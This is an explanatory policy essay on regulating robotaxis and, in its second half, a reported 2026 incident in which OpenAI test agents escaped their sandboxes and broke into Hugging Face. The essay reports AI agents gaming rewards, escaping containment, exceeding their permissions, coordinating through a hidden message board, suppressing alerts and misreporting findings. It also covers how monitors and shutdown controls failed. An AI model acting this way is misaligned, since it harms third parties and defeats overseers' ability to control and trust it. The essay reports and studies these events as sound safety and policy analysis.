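Such figures come from comparing the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, adjusted for where the robotaxis drive. Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, did this in 2025 for 56.7 million miles and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 40 to 99 per cent. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 170 million miles, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. At the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect about 1.9 deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

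The average human driver, drunk drivers included, is also an easy standard to beat, and a sober taxi driver in a new car would be a harder one. Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the NTSB, thinks self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than people do, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. That evidence applies much less to freeways, because the 2025 comparison used surface streets and Waymo had not yet opened its freeway service to the public.

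A system can be safer on average and still be far too dangerous in one setting. A fleet's overall crash rate is the sum, over every setting, of

share of miles × crash rate in that setting

Suppose that human drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles everywhere. Robotaxis have 1 in ordinary driving but 1,000 in freeway work zones, where they drive 0.1 per cent of their miles. Their overall rate is then about 2, or 80 per cent below the human rate, although in work zones they have serious crashes at 100 times the human rate. The table shows the results of four policies, assuming that human drivers take over any miles the robotaxis lose and that freeways make up a tenth of all miles.

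| Policy | Serious crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Allow robotaxis everywhere | 2.0 |
| Keep them out of work zones | 1.0 |
| Keep them off freeways | 1.9 |
| Ban them | 10 |

With these invented numbers, the best option is to keep robotaxis out of work zones, if the cars can reliably avoid them. A freeway ban is only slightly better than no restriction, and it would be slightly worse if freeways made up more than about 11 per cent of the miles. The ban does better if passengers take the same robotaxi on slower streets instead of switching to a human driver.

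The totals don't show who gets hurt. Without a limit, passengers and pedestrians are safer than before, but road workers face a risk 100 times higher so that other people can ride in taxis. A regulator could reasonably reject that trade-off even if it reduced the total number of crashes. The same applies to children at a bus stop, who may step into the road without looking and so depend on drivers to obey a signal.

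### Limits on fleet size, place, speed and weather

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that let the DMV impose limits of this kind. When public safety requires it, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather its cars operate in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can report a robotaxi's traffic violations to its manufacturer in a formal notice. Local emergency officials can also send a message declaring an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it.

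In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the new rules, officials can order such a cut without the company's agreement. This power matters most when a fault is serious but local. If officials can only suspend a whole service or leave it alone, they may tolerate a hazard to avoid stranding thousands of passengers or stopping a service that is mostly making the streets safer.

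Each kind of limit suits a different danger. A speed limit makes crashes less severe, and a weather limit can keep cars out of storms. A cap on fleet size limits the harm from a fault that the cars share, though it cannot make any single car safer. For example, robotaxis in San Francisco have shut down during a power outage, and 3,000 stalled cars would block far more fire engines than 300.

The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars, their software and their operation are safe. Before carrying the public, a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. That may expose common faults but not rare ones. The 11 closed-lane incidents took place over about six weeks. Even if Waymo's fleet was driving no more than it had a year earlier, they happened about once in a million miles, so a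 50,000-mile test would have had only a 5 per cent chance of including one.

Officials therefore have to learn much of what they need to know after a service opens. California's DMV will collect data on miles driven, hard braking, system failures and stranded vehicles. It no longer requires a report each time a test driver switches off the automation, because those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

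So many intermediate options could also make officials too lenient. A company could lose permission to drive on one road or in one kind of weather at a time, and officials would always have another limit to try before suspending it. If officials applied the "no feasible standard" test for consumer products, a narrower measure would always seem feasible. To prevent this, the DMV could announce in advance what would trigger the next step, such as one more robotaxi entering a closed lane.

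### The case for banning robotaxis

Limits would not satisfy some opponents. The Teamsters, an American union that represents many drivers, have supported bills requiring a human operator in self-driving vehicles, which would destroy the robotaxi business. Activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel, who want fewer cars in the city whether or not a human is driving, disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

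The safety argument for an outright ban is that pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test of unfinished machines. Companies discover many faults only when cars encounter buses, floods and roadworks on public streets, and each repair leaves other faults to find. Cities already have taxis, buses and trains, so people could manage without robotaxis. Opponents of robotaxis can also argue that a bad update could make thousands of cars dangerous overnight, which no human driver's mistake could do.

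This argument is right about how companies find faults, and the record of failed fixes strengthens it. It is weaker on what would replace the robotaxis. If robotaxis have 2 serious crashes per 100 million miles and human drivers have 10, a ban reduces serious crashes only if less than a fifth of the lost miles go to human drivers. Many passengers would probably take an ordinary taxi or their own car instead. A bad update is dangerous, but a company can install updates in a few cars first, and a cap on fleet size limits the damage if that precaution fails.

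The objections about jobs and street space are objections of principle. A perfect safety record might even make them more urgent, because the service would grow faster. A city could ban robotaxis to protect drivers' livelihoods, but it should defend the ban on that ground and admit that some people may die as a result.

### When to escalate

When a hazard occurs in one setting, officials should first stop the system there, even if no one has been hurt. They should set a boundary that the machine can reliably detect and inspectors can check. For Waymo, that meant keeping its cars off freeways entirely, because its attempts to avoid only the closed lanes had failed. If the cars also began driving into roadworks on city streets, the restriction would have to widen again, and suspending the whole service might be the only option that worked.

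A failed repair is a reason to have a regulator rather than the company decide whether the next one is good enough. Waymo judged its own school-bus and freeway fixes adequate and kept driving or returned to the road. Now it must convince the DMV before it can go back to the freeway. Requiring approval after a failed repair is sensible, and for a fault that could kill a child or a road worker, it might well have been sensible from the start. The requirement need not imply that the fault is permanent, since a second failure may have a different cause from the first, as the remote assistant's mistake showed.

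Regulators should suspend an operator that hides information from them, even if the fault is rare and easy to fix, because every milder measure depends on honest reports. Before lifting the suspension, they should require outside access to the company's records as well as a software update. Nothing in Waymo's recall filings resembles Cruise's omission, although Koopman notes that in all three of his cases the recall came only after prominent news stories.

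None of this justifies banning all robotaxis. One company, Cruise, kept silent about the dragging, and the closed-lane incidents involved one company's software. The DMV could check whether other companies' cars have the same fault by giving every company the kind of track test that Arizona could have used after the Uber crash, with cones and a parked patrol car instead of a dummy. It could then repeat the test with a different layout, so that a company could not pass by training its cars on one arrangement of cones.

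## AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, during a test that was supposed to isolate them from the outside world, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Waymo's cars, by contrast, made their mistakes on roads they were allowed to use. People have since cited the break-in as a reason for better tests, for slower development and for a ban.

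### What the agents did

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this benchmark, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from the other agents.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared, and other agents soon found the messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated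 that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

The agents were trying to get a better score on a benchmark. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a second check to disqualify such answers. They searched Hugging Face for clues about that check. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and by the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have received full marks for the flags they already had without breaking in.

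The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one and obtained some private data. ITPro reported that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but they then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests. Nobody was physically hurt, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

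Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found no attempt by any agent to alert a human.

### Causes and missed warnings

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The evidence that they persisted with impossible tasks is especially clear. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

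Training had probably made the cheating worse. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for shortcuts more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training rewarded them for it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argued in September that when a scoring program fails to detect successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time.

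Warnings had been appearing for two months. Agents left the first message on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software store. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but those in charge of the repair did not understand what the board had been for. Testing resumed, and within about a day the agents had built another board.

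OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

The outside investigation left large gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have been too charitable. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

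### One event, three conclusions

The break-in has become evidence for at least three positions, each of which disputes a different premise of its opponents.

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | Premise it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The test was faulty and OpenAI should fix it | Impossible tasks, rewarded cheating, monitors that were not running | The cause lies in autonomy, not in one build or operator |
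| Nobody can yet build such agents safely | Similar incidents in other models and at other companies | Engineers can remove the causes |
| Governments should stop the race | Missed warnings, late disclosure, pressure from competitors | Someone will make the owners carry out repairs |

Bengio's explanation fits the first row, but imperfectly. If scoring programs often miss clever cheating, then every company that trains agents with them has the same problem, and a better version of ExploitGym will not solve it. OpenAI has moved somewhat towards the second position. In a September statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), it doubted that the industry had solved alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

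OpenAI and its critics have also made arguments that support each other's policies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If Bonta is right, one operator is at fault, and a court can correct it while other companies keep operating. If OpenAI is right, the fault is shared across the industry, which is what someone arguing for a general halt needs to show.

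### Two pauses and the repairs that followed

OpenAI's first response was to pause reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the two-week pause. During that time, the company strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

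On 20 September another research model escaped through a gap in the filter meant to block internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI again suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days, and decided not to resume training the model that had escaped.

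The second escape shows that the August repairs had improved detection much more than the ability to act on it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on the job to shut itself down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes further measures. Frontier models, the most advanced ones, now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

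The company also requires safety cases, as California does of robotaxi operators. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

A replay of the July attack suggests that the new monitoring would have helped a great deal. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, so the replay doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar behavior. September's alert is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what that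 model would do.

In both pauses, OpenAI set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met it. Waymo did the same before the DMV stepped in. Competition makes this arrangement more worrying. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that pausing put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI did not know whether its rivals applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any incident. Companies cannot easily solve the problem by agreeing to slow down together. According to TechSpot, an antitrust lawsuit was triggered in part when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower development.

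### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance because it harms a considerable number of people and the harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. No court has ruled on either claim.

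The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The missed warnings strongly support this claim. OpenAI had evidence by late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, even if nobody could have predicted the exact route into Hugging Face.

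The lawsuit could force OpenAI to carry out a repair. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has not asked for a ban. The fines alone would hardly matter. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each case counted as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000, half of what Wijk and colleagues spent on computing to analyse the attack. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more, but it may take years, and the models will be different by then.

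### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It combines two of the council's five responses, a prohibition and a moratorium.

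Unlike most accidents, the break-in supports such a bill with evidence that building a system can be dangerous in itself. These agents attacked another company before anyone had released the main model behind them.

The July agents were not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not have covered the test. Whether the bill covers such agents therefore depends on its list of precursors. The magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the bill would reach systems people already use. A broad list would outlaw ordinary coding assistants, while a narrow one might miss a research model that can break into servers. Mitchell and colleagues had the same drafting problem with their two definitions of full autonomy. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would be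 easier to defend, but it might not have covered ExploitGym, which tested agents' ability to attack software.

OpenAI has proposed a milder limit. In early December, InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted common standards that would cap how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the cap as confidence in safety methods grows. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the cap.

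### Is the fault class-wide?

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but did not tell the authorities until September, three months later. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

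Forlini describes several other incidents. A model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request, and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Another model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, an AI model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

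In most of these cases an agent met an obstacle, found an unauthorised way round it and carried on. Several models did this in different tasks, so a fault in ExploitGym cannot fully explain it. Rewarding agents for finishing tasks is a more likely common cause, and other companies train agents that way too. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

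These lists are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 cases drawn from public sources come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. That probably reflects which company publishes detailed reports more than whose agents behave worst. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. No one has published the number of tasks in which an agent could have misbehaved, so people outside the companies cannot calculate a rate.

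The break-in should count as one large accident, much like a bad update in every robotaxi, rather than as 700 separate failures. One agent's discovery reached hundreds of others with the same training. If 20,000 agents were running, the 700 attackers made up 3.5 per cent of them, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

The fault is therefore probably common to all agents that learn by being rewarded for results. Other autonomous systems may not have it, and a different method of training might avoid it.

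### Small accidents as warnings

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning a reason to strengthen safeguards. Some people who fear a much larger disaster hope such events will lead to a ban. They argue that governments will not accept the losses a ban would cause while the danger is only a theory, so a small accident may be the only thing that makes a ban possible in time.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne take a related thought further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They argue that some safety work could make things worse:

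1. AI systems will fail sooner or later.
2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it will do.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.
4. Safety measures may therefore increase the total expected harm.

A climber who is bound to fall is better off slipping near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues consider two replies, that safety work might prevent failure altogether or that it might limit the damage, and think both face serious obstacles.

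How much this should worry anyone depends on what happens after the small accident. Let *h* be the harm it does and *H* the harm of a later disaster. Let *s* be the chance that the accident leads to a lasting halt, and *c* the chance that safety work prevents the disaster. Allowing the accident costs, on average, *h* + (1 − *s*)*H*, while preventing it and relying on safety work costs (1 − *c*)*H*. Allowing it is better only when

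s > c + h/H

If the disaster would be 100 times as bad as the accident and safety work has an even chance of preventing it, *s* has to exceed 51 per cent. The events of 2026 give little reason to think *s* is that high. The break-in led to the August pause, a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill two months later, but Congress had not passed a ban by early December.

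The argument is much stronger against safety measures that prevent only small accidents. If *c* is zero, *s* needs to be only slightly more than 1 per cent. A company that trains its models to stop committing minor, visible offences without changing the underlying tendency could be removing the warning signs of a danger that remains. Central shutdown controls, by contrast, could also limit a larger failure, though they may give their owners the confidence to build something more powerful.

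Properly sealed tests are a better source of warnings than real break-ins. Investigators learned most of what they know about this one from transcripts, which a sealed test would also have produced. Governments could require companies to publish near misses and let outsiders study them. A real break-in may also speed up the race for such systems, because the agents' success showed every military and intelligence service what they can do, and OpenAI thinks that states increasingly want the strongest ones for national security.

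### The five questions applied to the break-in

The immediate causes of the accident are clear. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, rewarded similar cheating in training and left its monitors off. Evidence is missing about how training produced such a strong tendency to cheat, and that would settle whether the fault can be trained out. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its customers' version. This is good evidence that the setting matters, but it doesn't show that the tendency is gone.

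It is still uncertain whether anyone can remove the fault. The first repair lasted about a day, and another escape followed the second within weeks. The measures introduced after the September pause have been in place for only about nine weeks. Under the old monitoring, nine weeks with no reported incidents would have been almost no evidence that they work, since OpenAI took until August or September to discover three of the June incidents it disclosed in October. Alerts are now faster, which makes the lack of reports somewhat better evidence. But agents inside the company have suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and OpenAI's own research has found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press.

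People survived this failure easily. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and at least one agent held back from deleting or restarting the company's servers when it could have. The argument that there is only one try is about more capable systems, which might leave people less time to respond. The break-in makes two of that argument's premises more plausible, namely that agents can get out of a test before anyone trusts them and that they can work together without instructions. It does not show how likely a later escape would be to be fatal.

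The evidence is weakest on what is lost by stopping. OpenAI has described its own delays and monitoring expenses, but nobody has published an estimate of what the public lost through the two pauses. That loss was probably small, because the pauses were short and OpenAI continued to release models. A general halt would cause a far greater loss. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the L.A. Times, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A government that depends on this investment will find it harder to order a halt, though the amount invested does not measure the benefit to the public.

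Narrower measures would very probably have prevented the July attack. OpenAI could have run the monitors it already had, isolated the sandboxes completely and rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible. It has now done the first two and is expanding the third. After two failed repairs, someone outside the company should also have to approve a restart, as the DMV must for Waymo on freeways. Inspectors should be able to see the logs, because otherwise the public has only OpenAI's word that the next test is sealed. A suspension on those terms would address the fault the break-in revealed without stopping work on safer agents.
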